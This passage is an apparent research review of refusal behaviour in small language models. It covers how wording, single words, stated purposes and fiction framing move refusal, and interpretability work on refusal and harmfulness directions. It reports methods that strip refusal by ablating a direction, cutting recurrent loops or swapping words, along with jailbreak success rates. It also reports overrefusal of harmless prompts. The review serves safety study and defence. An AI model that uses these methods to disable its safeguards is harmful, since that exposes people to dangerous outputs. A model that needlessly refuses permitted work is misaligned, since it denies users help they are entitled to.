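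Changing the judge's instructions can shift results by similar amounts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's prompt. Comparing rates between studies is therefore risky. Comparisons within Zhou and colleagues' test are less affected, because one judge with fixed instructions scored every form and agreed well with a human labeller (a kappa of 0.86 on unsafe compliance).

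For small models, the best evidence on rewording whole sentences concerns rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied five models, four of them small, and report that ordinary rewrites can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test with one response per prompt would miss a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but in the two-outcome formula that rise means the margin has fallen by about 4.6. The same fall would move a prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time well past the boundary.

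Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested several small models on about 10,000 harmless prompts arranged in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of them (4.65% and 4.66%), but their "confusion rates" were 40.9% and 0.40%. The method compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered, and scores how far they differ in their tokens' internal representations, in the probabilities of their tokens and in how predictable the text is to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score above a threshold. Since the score rises as the prompts become less alike, a high rate might mean that the nearest answered prompts weren't close paraphrases. The two models clearly differ on this measure, but it doesn't measure how often either one refuses one phrasing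 of a prompt and answers another.

### The effect of a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of individual words in eight models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, seven of them small. They added one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

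A model may be able to identify the stray word and still treat it as part of the request. In a separate chat, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B which word someone had inserted by accident. When it named the right word with a probability above 90%, the insertion still raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position. When the researchers appended ten other alarming words to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the model's refusals addressed the added word as part of the user's request.

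Replacing a single word can make a model refuse less often. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. In harmful prompts, a similar replacement lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points. The share of responses that a guard model rated harmful rose by at most 4 points, so most of the prompts that were no longer refused don't seem to have produced dangerous answers. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no milder synonym that kept the meaning. For the rest, language models rather than people judged whether the meaning stayed the same, so some replacements may have softened the request.

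Prompts near the boundary are the easiest to move. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by their expected effect on refusal, then appended a sample of them to new prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Words from the bottom of the ranking lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points on average, and words from the top raised it by 36.7. Under the two-outcome formula, those changes from a starting probability of 50% correspond to margin shifts of about −0.7 and +1.9. For a prompt with a margin of 4, a fall of 0.7 would lower the refusal probability only from 98% to 96%.

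Before making the ranking, the researchers picked 24 words in six groups that they expected to reassure the model, including educational, professional and fictional words. None of the groups reliably lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusals, and words suggesting containment raised them by 7.5 points.

Part of this sensitivity may come from the stock phrases in safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained only on reasons for refusing with models trained on those reasons preceded by a refusal statement. It reports that models trained with the statement refused harmless but suspicious-looking prompts more often. A fixed opening with no safety language also had this effect, which suggests that repetition itself plays a role. In another test, the researchers added the refusal statement only to training responses that contained a chosen keyword, about 51 out of 256. They conclude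 that the association between the phrase and the keyword also affects false refusals. A model can thus learn to associate refusing with a word as well as with the harm the word usually signals.

### The effect of a stated purpose

A stated purpose gives the model new information, so a different answer is not necessarily inconsistent. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four frontier models to respond to a claim with a rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. It combined 80 claims with seven framings and sampled five responses to each prompt at $T = 1.0$. Two models refused often, and their refusal rates depended heavily on the framing.

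| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| With a stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| As examples for debate students | 0.6% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at most 1.1% of the time under any framing. The content of the claim had little effect on the refusal rate. Averaged over all models and framings, the rate ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims, even though some claims were established facts and others were plainly false.

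This can be reconciled with Heverin's finding that the request matters more than its phrasing. In DeflectBench, the claim is only the topic, and the fallacy is the output requested. Changing which fallacy the prompt asked for moved refusals by more than 80 points in some cases. Stating a purpose also changes more than the phrasing, because a user who announces an intent to manipulate gives the model a reason to refuse, while a teacher has a legitimate use for examples. The responses reflected this difference, since 89% to 99% of those written for debate students named the fallacy they contained.

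The framings changed the role, the output format and the stated intent together, so Kanke's results don't isolate the effect of purpose. They do show how much weight some models give to a statement they can't check. A single educational word had no effect on Qwen3.5-4B, whereas a full teaching scenario almost eliminated refusals in two much larger models. The latter result concerns a mild harm, however, and may not apply to serious ones.

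*RefusalBench* (2026) found a similar effect in biology, where it tried four alternative framings on 36 research prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points in the others. The large differences appeared mainly under a framing that stressed safety restrictions, so some of the models may just have been following that instruction.

### Personas and response formats

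*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined false refusals on harmless tasks in 16 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, 12 of them small. The prompts asked how a particular kind of person would label a text, using 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and nine paraphrases of the question. All the models used greedy decoding.

The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and finally the wording. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of prompts and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. On average, the models refused 14.7% of prompts to rate offensiveness, 5.6% of prompts to rate politeness and 1.4% of prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Refusals also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for prompts about a Black person and 4.2% for prompts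 about an able-bodied person.

Wording has a large effect in some models despite its low rank. The nine paraphrases combined three phrasings with three response formats, ranging from an open answer to a forced choice. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of all the offensiveness prompts, but 39.7% of those that allowed an open answer. About a third of the prompts allowed an open answer, so nearly all of the refusals must have been to those prompts. The effect looks minor when averaged over 16 models because several of them almost never refused anything.

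Not all of these refusals were about safety. The researchers counted any response that began with one of a list of phrases as a refusal, and they note that a model may decline because it lacks context or can't adopt the persona. The list also included "no," which can begin a real answer.

### Finding harmless prompts near the boundary

Random rewording is a slow way to find harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, developed a faster method called RASS, for Representation-Aware Safety Sampling. It uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally at the last token of a prompt:

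1. A language model writes harmful seed prompts and rewrites each one into several harmless prompts that resemble it.
2. The researchers collect 120 harmless prompts per language that several models refuse. These serve as anchors.
3. They average the target model's hidden states over the anchors, subtract the average over a set of harmful prompts, and scale the result to length one. This gives a vector $v$ that points from harmful prompts towards wrongly refused ones.
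4. They score each rewritten prompt by how closely its change from the harmful seed follows that vector.
5. A moderation step removes prompts that are still harmful, and the researchers keep the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each language and category.

If $x$ is the hidden state of the rewritten prompt and $s$ that of its seed, both compressed to fewer dimensions, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{(x - s) \cdot v}{\lVert x - s \rVert}.$$

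The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the direction of the change, not its size. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal margin near zero, so the selected prompts have to be tested by checking whether models refuse them.

Llama 2 7B refused 6.0% of the harmless English prompts in the original pool and 61.3% of the selected ones. The increase was much smaller in models that seldom refused the original prompts. The rate rose from 1.5% to 4.3% for ChatGLM3 6B, and from 1.6% to 2.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

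Pan and colleagues then used preference training to make models answer such prompts. They compared prompts selected by RASS with a random sample from the pool. They measured refusals on their own benchmark, MORBench, and on OR-Bench-1k, an existing set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Random prompts | RASS prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
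| Llama 2, OR-Bench-1k | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, OR-Bench-1k | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

RASS prompts did better than random ones in all four comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and chance could explain much of that difference. The total reduction was modest, at 0.8 to 2.8 points. The table covers only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the training also made the models more willing to answer harmful ones. Finding the prompts a model wrongly refuses seems much easier than correcting the refusals. Even after training on prompts chosen to correct them, Qwen 2.5 still refused almost half of OR-Bench-1k.

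## What happens inside a small model when it refuses?

Small models seem to compute whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and the two results can conflict. Researchers can read a harmfulness signal at the end of the user's request and a refusal signal just before the response begins. Strengthening the refusal signal makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing it nearly eliminates refusals in some models but barely affects others.

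### Activations, layers and directions

A model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for every token of the prompt. A series of layers updates each token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. The final layer's list for the last token determines the score of each possible next token. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each list contains 2,048 numbers.

Such a list is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. If refused prompts tend to lie further along some direction than answered ones, a prompt's position along that direction helps predict whether the model will refuse it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

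Researchers study activations mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the model will refuse. An intervention changes the activations while the model runs, to see whether the response changes too. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its response, so only an intervention can show what causes a refusal. For example, in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a model instructed to withhold an answer never gave it, but a probe recovered the answer from the activations every time.

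### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference:

$$d = \operatorname{mean} h(\text{harmful}) - \operatorname{mean} h(\text{harmless}),$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token. When they removed the part of each activation that lay along $d$, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added more of $d$, the models refused harmless ones. Since changing the direction changed the behaviour both ways, the direction does more than reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model.

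The last step of the model's computation shows how a direction can act on the refusal margin. Apart from a rescaling step, each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. If $w_r$ and $w_a$ are the weights for a refusing token and an answering token, adding $\alpha d$ to the activation changes the margin to

$$m' = m + \alpha\,(w_r - w_a)\cdot d.$$

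Doubling the push $\alpha$ therefore doubles the shift in the margin. In practice this is only approximate, because researchers usually push at a middle layer and later layers can distort the effect.

Later work found more structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal and form "concept cones", regions in which a range of directions has the same effect. Zhang and Sun (2025) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that models already refuse some requests before chat training, so safety training may strengthen an existing tendency rather than create one.

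Joad and colleagues then computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some concerned hate speech or help with crimes, while others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of requests that were incomplete or that treated the model as a person. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (cosine similarity of 0.92), but those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost at right angles to each other (−0.06).

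Pushing along any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the model normally refused half of each kind. Stronger pushes made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds but did not make it better at telling them apart. In the strongest test reported for Gemma, the model refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones.

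The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Pushing the model along the direction for requests that treat it as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those for hate speech and crime produced moral objections.

This steady rise is evidence of a graded quantity inside the model, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses any single prompt at a given strength. The share of prompts refused would also rise smoothly if the model switched from answering to refusing at a different threshold for each prompt.

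To explain why such different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) that best separated the two sets of prompts. In one of the three Gemma layers they examined, 517 features appeared on all 11 lists, when chance would have produced almost none. The directions therefore seem to combine a shared core of features in different proportions, along with more specialised features that affect the style of the refusal.

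Removing a direction gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any of the seven safety-related directions cut refusals of the harmful test prompts from 50% to between 0% and 15%. In Llama, removing any of the 11 directions left the rate between 35% and 64%. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal. That may be right, but the weak effect could also mean that their directions were poor choices for Llama. They took all of them from a fixed token position and nearly the same layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched for the position and layer that worked best.

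### Harmfulness and refusal can disagree

Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts might represent either harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

They began by removing the chat-template tokens that stand between the request and the response. Without these tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. Each model had already processed the whole request by then, so the template tokens must contribute to the refusal itself. This led the researchers to compare the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template:

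1. At each position, they averaged the activations over harmful requests that the model refused, and separately over harmless requests that it answered.
2. They collected requests that the model had handled wrongly, meaning harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused.
3. They checked which of the two averages these requests resembled more.

If $\mu_1$ is the average for refused harmful requests and $\mu_2$ the average for answered harmless ones, the score is

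$$s = \cos(h, \mu_1) - \cos(h, \mu_2).$$

At the end of the request, the model's internal states for requests it handled wrongly grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly resembled the average for harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse mostly resembled the average for harmless ones. At the end of the template, the states grouped instead by whether the model refused the request.

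A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless. The harmless requests that were refused came from XSTest, whose prompts use alarming words in innocent contexts, which fits the earlier finding that a single such word can raise refusal rates. A model can also answer a request that it represents as harmful. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still had positive harmfulness scores.

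To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from one position and a refusal direction from the other. At the best layer, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. They suggest that a harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but isn't always enough to cause it.

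The researchers then devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, the correct reply is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", while reversing the refusal direction left it at "Certainly".

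The test is good evidence that the two directions do different things, though the comparison isn't perfectly even. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had little effect otherwise. They also had to change the wording for some models because those models ignored the question and responded to the original request. They say their work proves that a separate harmfulness signal exists but doesn't fully explain it. Changing the activations can alter a model's judgement or its reply, but these interventions don't measure how likely an unaltered model is to refuse a particular request.

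The harmfulness signal also varies more by topic than the refusal signal. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the same category's refusal direction. When the researchers reversed this harmfulness direction on requests from its own category, every reply changed, but reversing the political campaigning direction on those requests changed only 32% of replies.

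### Using the harmfulness signal as a detector

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it answers, software could read that signal and block the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages the harmfulness score at the end of the request across all layers, and labels the request harmful if the average is positive. It needs no second model because it uses activations the chat model already computes.

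They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, on prompts that each chat model had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each detector labelled correctly. "Suffix", "persuasion" and "template" are three kinds of jailbreak.

| Chat model and detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
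| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in 3. Its largest gains were on persuasion, where it still missed between a quarter and more than half of the harmful prompts. For some of these, the harmfulness signal that the detector relies on had itself turned negative.

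Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a separate dataset, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of unsafe prompts and passed 92.6% of safe ones. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions of Latent Guard caught only about a third of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged more safe ones than Llama Guard 3 did. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but passed only 35.3% of the safe ones.

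On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught between 20% and 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. When the researchers added a small number of examples from each category (50, for instance), it caught between 83% and 95%. Latent Guard can therefore adapt with few examples, but it seems to need examples of the kinds of harm it will face, as one would expect if the harmfulness signal differs by topic.

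Refusal can apparently weaken while the signal behind it stays in place. After the researchers retrained the chat models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models answered new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

A chat model without a reasoning stage has to begin either refusing or answering with its first few tokens, and these shape the rest of the response. If $o$ stands for a possible opening, the refusal probability is

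$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid o).$$

When a given opening $o$ almost always leads to the same outcome, $P(\text{refuse} \mid o)$ is close to 0 or 1, and the probability of refusal is roughly the total probability of the refusing openings. A small change in the activations just before the response can then determine whether the whole response is a refusal. Safety training makes the outcome depend more on the opening because it changes the first tokens much more than the later ones.

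However, a model that starts to refuse may still go on to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied factual questions that models couldn't answer correctly. The models either admitted this, which he counted as a refusal, or gave a confident wrong answer. He took questions that a model had answered wrongly and pushed its activations towards refusal. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, a strong enough push made every response begin with a refusing token. But only about a third of those responses in Qwen3-1.7B ended as refusals, and the rest went back to answering. In Gemma, 87% ended as refusals after a very strong push and 30% to 40% after a weaker one.

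Forcing Qwen3-1.7B to begin with the refusing words, without changing its activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time. This suggests that the push worked mainly by changing the opening words. For these questions, $P(\text{refuse} \mid o)$ was only about one third even when the opening was a refusal. The model may be more likely to continue a refusal once it has begun if the request is harmful, since Kazei used only harmless questions that the model had already tried to answer.

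### When a model reasons first

A reasoning model can settle whether it will refuse or comply at any point in its chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* examines where this happens in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and in OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each model generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five responses from each chain. A judge scored the responses from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

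Suppose a prompt has two chains, one followed only by refusals and the other only by answers. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the prompt but 0 within each chain. All four models had prompts close to this pattern, and holding the chain fixed substantially reduced the variation overall. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003.

The researchers looked more closely at prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within chains. If every score were 0 or 1, an overall standard deviation of 0.43 or more would mean that the model complied in roughly a quarter to three quarters of its responses. Many of these prompts must therefore lie in or near the coin-flip region.

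To find when the outcome settled, the researchers cut the chains off after successive sentences and let the model continue ten times from each cut. On 32 of the selected prompts, the outcomes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model distilled from a larger one by learning to imitate its output, mostly settled early, often after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. The same sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in a Qwen model distilled from the same larger model. Another opening had a less consistent effect across the two models, scoring 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model.

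In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. The paper suggests that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function, but the two models also differ in size and safety training, so the cause is unclear. The chain mattered unusually much for the 32 prompts, so most refusals may not depend so heavily on an opening sentence.

Removing a refusal direction made all four models comply more often with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from their other abilities.

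### Models of 1 to 4 billion parameters

Kazei's work is among the closest to the smallest models, although it concerns missing knowledge rather than harm. He put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and trained probes on the activations just before the first response token. A probe might only pick up cues in the question, such as a recent date, so he compared each one with classifiers that saw only the question and its category.

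The probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma. In Llama the advantage was 2.2 points, which is within the noise, but it was 18 to 25 points on two other question sets. The activations therefore seem to hold information about an upcoming refusal that isn't obvious from the question alone.

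He also found three candidate refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B using three different methods. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing along any of them made most responses that had been wrong answers begin as refusals. Joad and colleagues saw the same pattern in models about five times larger. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers unchanged, so the direction seems to affect whether the model attempts an answer rather than what it knows.

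*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals of harmful requests in models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of layers several times, and its operator can choose fewer loops to save time and money. The Ouro models in the paper's main tests normally use four loops.

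The researchers measured a refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's last column compares the refusal direction after one loop with the direction after four.

| Model | Harm probe, 1 loop | Harm probe, 4 loops | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 4 loops | Similarity of directions |
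|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 26 points | 74 points | 0.41 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 13 points | 83 points | 0.49 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 46 points | 83 points | 0.84 |

After one loop, a probe could identify harmful prompts almost as well as after four, but the models' refusals were far less selective. This fits the distinction Zhao and colleagues draw between harmfulness and refusal. Azizi and colleagues propose that the refusal direction needs later loops to settle, and note that it settled earliest in the model that lost the least of its refusal gap. Evidence from three models is only suggestive, and the two smaller ones don't follow the pattern, since the one with the higher similarity lost more of its gap.

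Many one-loop responses were too garbled to count, which left only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The two-loop results are more reliable because 99% of that model's responses to harmful prompts were coherent. With two loops instead of four, the model helped with 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8%, while its accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 77.5% to 69.2%.

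They also measured something close to a refusal margin by comparing the probability of a fixed complying sentence with that of a fixed refusal. On harmful prompts, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability 40.5% of the time with four loops and 77.0% with one. On harmless prompts, the figure rose only from 76.0% to 78.0%. The change on harmful prompts is direct evidence that the balance between refusing and complying shifts inside the model. The percentages themselves are less informative, because the same model actually refused 87% of harmful prompts with four loops. The larger Thinking model showed no effect on this measure.

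Removing the refusal direction with all four loops running cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The two Thinking models have extra reasoning training, so their smaller drops resemble the weaker effect in the reasoning models above. So in at least some very small models, refusal doesn't depend on one easily removed direction.

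Adding the direction back after one loop restored selective refusal only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. It raised that model's refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless prompts from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, it raised refusals of both kinds of prompt by similar amounts.

In ordinary models, which run each layer once, refusal isn't always the first ability to disappear when they lose computation. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths ability. In recurrent models, refusal seems to weaken at lower depths partly because safety training is applied only at full depth. When Azizi and colleagues instead trained Ouro-1.4B at randomly chosen depths, its refusal gap after one loop averaged 43 points over three training runs, compared with 7 points for standard safety training.

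### Training more than one route to refusal

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it defaults to denying access when part of it breaks. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models do the opposite. In four models, removing one direction was enough to disable refusal, and all six kinds of jailbreak they tested weakened that direction. Their remedy trains the model to refuse by several routes:

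1. They find a direction that the model currently depends on to refuse.
2. They block that direction, along with any found in earlier rounds, while training the model to refuse harmful prompts without them.
3. At the same time, they train it to keep responding to harmless prompts as the original model did.
4. They repeat the process for ten rounds and keep the version that performs best on a separate set of harmful prompts.

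The table shows the average success rate of the six jailbreaks and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Jailbreak success, before | After | XSTest answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
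| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The training clearly helps against these attacks, including in the smallest model, but it usually increases needless refusals. The size of that increase is uncertain because the test used only 50 XSTest prompts, and it may be larger on other material, since 200 different XSTest prompts were part of the training data. The method has a small advantage over the strongest alternative, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist harmful changes to its activations. Averaged over all five models, jailbreaks succeeded 1.64% of the time with the method and 2.08% with latent adversarial training, a difference that just misses statistical significance ($p = 0.051$). Coalson and Hong's models also answered more of the harmless prompts, averaging 88.5% compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

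There is good evidence that the training creates redundancy. When the researchers removed all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B, it gave harmful responses to only 1% of harmful prompts. In a version that blocked only the latest direction in each round, the figure was 97%. But the last five directions showed almost no activity on harmful prompts, so the later rounds may have produced a non-linear mechanism that a single direction can't capture.

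These results show that refusal can become harder to disable. They don't show whether it also becomes less graded, because a jailbreak success rate doesn't measure how often the model refuses the same ordinary request over repeated runs. A model could have several mechanisms that produce refusal and still be about as likely to comply as to refuse when a request activates all of them weakly.

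## Why can a request that mixes fiction with real harm come close to a coin-flip?

A request for fiction with harmful content gives a model one reason to answer and another to refuse. When these reasons shift the refusal margin by similar amounts in opposite directions, the margin is near zero, and the model refuses in about half of repeated samples. Role-play experiments support part of this explanation by showing that a role-play setting can weaken the signal that leads to refusal while the model's internal signal of harm stays strong. There is only indirect evidence of how many mixed requests produce a nearly even split.

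### What a story changes

Fiction makes some harms impossible. XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, pairs questions about the private details of fictional characters with similar questions about real people. These pairs are easy to label because a cartoon character has no privacy to lose, so a model should answer the question about the character and refuse the one about the person. Such pairs were an early way to test whether a model reacts to actual harm or to words that often accompany it.

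Instructions are harder cases because they still work when a character speaks them. A character who explains how to commit fraud harms nobody in the story, but a reader can use the explanation as if it came from a manual.

Suppose a crime novelist asks a model for help with a poisoning scene, and the requests become more demanding:

1. A guest at a dinner party drinks a glass of wine, collapses and dies, while the host pretends to be shocked.
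2. The novelist asks for more realism, such as the other guests' confusion and what the detective notices about the host.
3. The host confesses, names a real poison and gives a believable account of getting hold of it.
4. The confession has to include the amount, the preparation and the way to avoid detection, all accurate enough to work.
5. The novelist asks the model to confirm that the method would work outside the book.

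The death scene and the detective's observations would not help anyone poison a real person, but the accurate confession would. One rough test is to remove the story and see whether a working method is left. The confession at step 3 is harder to classify. Published mysteries often name real poisons, but a "believable account" of getting one could be anything from a passing remark to usable instructions. By step 5, the story no longer adds anything to the request.

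A scene about a poisoning seldom needs accurate technical detail, since few readers could check it. Some novelists care about accuracy anyway, so asking for it isn't proof of bad intent. A novelist and a poisoner may send the model exactly the same words.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, bans detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, and it makes no exception for fiction. The only exception lets a model translate, summarise or otherwise rework restricted material the user has supplied, without adding to it. The *Model Spec* also treats disguised content, such as instructions written backwards or in cipher, the same as undisguised content. The same reasoning would cover instructions spoken by a character.

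OpenAI gives depiction more freedom. It allows gore in appropriate artistic contexts, so the story can describe the guest's death vividly. Sexual content involving minors, fictional or real, is the only subject for which OpenAI makes no exception.

These rules date from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document since. That December, OpenAI added principles for teenage users, as its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention fiction among the changes they list for the August 2026 version.

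Anthropic relies more on weighing costs and benefits in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic says that fiction can have great value and may explore crime or torture, or even call for specific information about how to commit crimes. It also says that some people use creative work as cover for harmful requests, and asks Claude to weigh that risk against the value of the work. It lists refusing to engage with clearly fictional scenarios as overcautious. But it wants Claude to withhold real help with weapons that could kill many people, even from someone who probably has a legitimate reason for asking.

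To decide borderline cases, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. This amounts to a rough comparison of costs. If a fraction $p$ of the senders would misuse the answer, each causing harm $H$, and each of the others would gain a benefit $B$, then refusing is better when

$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

If one in 1,000 people sending a request would misuse the answer, refusing is worthwhile only if the harm from that misuse is more than 999 times the benefit to one honest sender. The harm from a convincing murder scene is far below that threshold, but the harm from a recipe for a mass-casualty weapon is well above it. Anthropic also considers how freely available the information is, which affects how much harm the answer would add.

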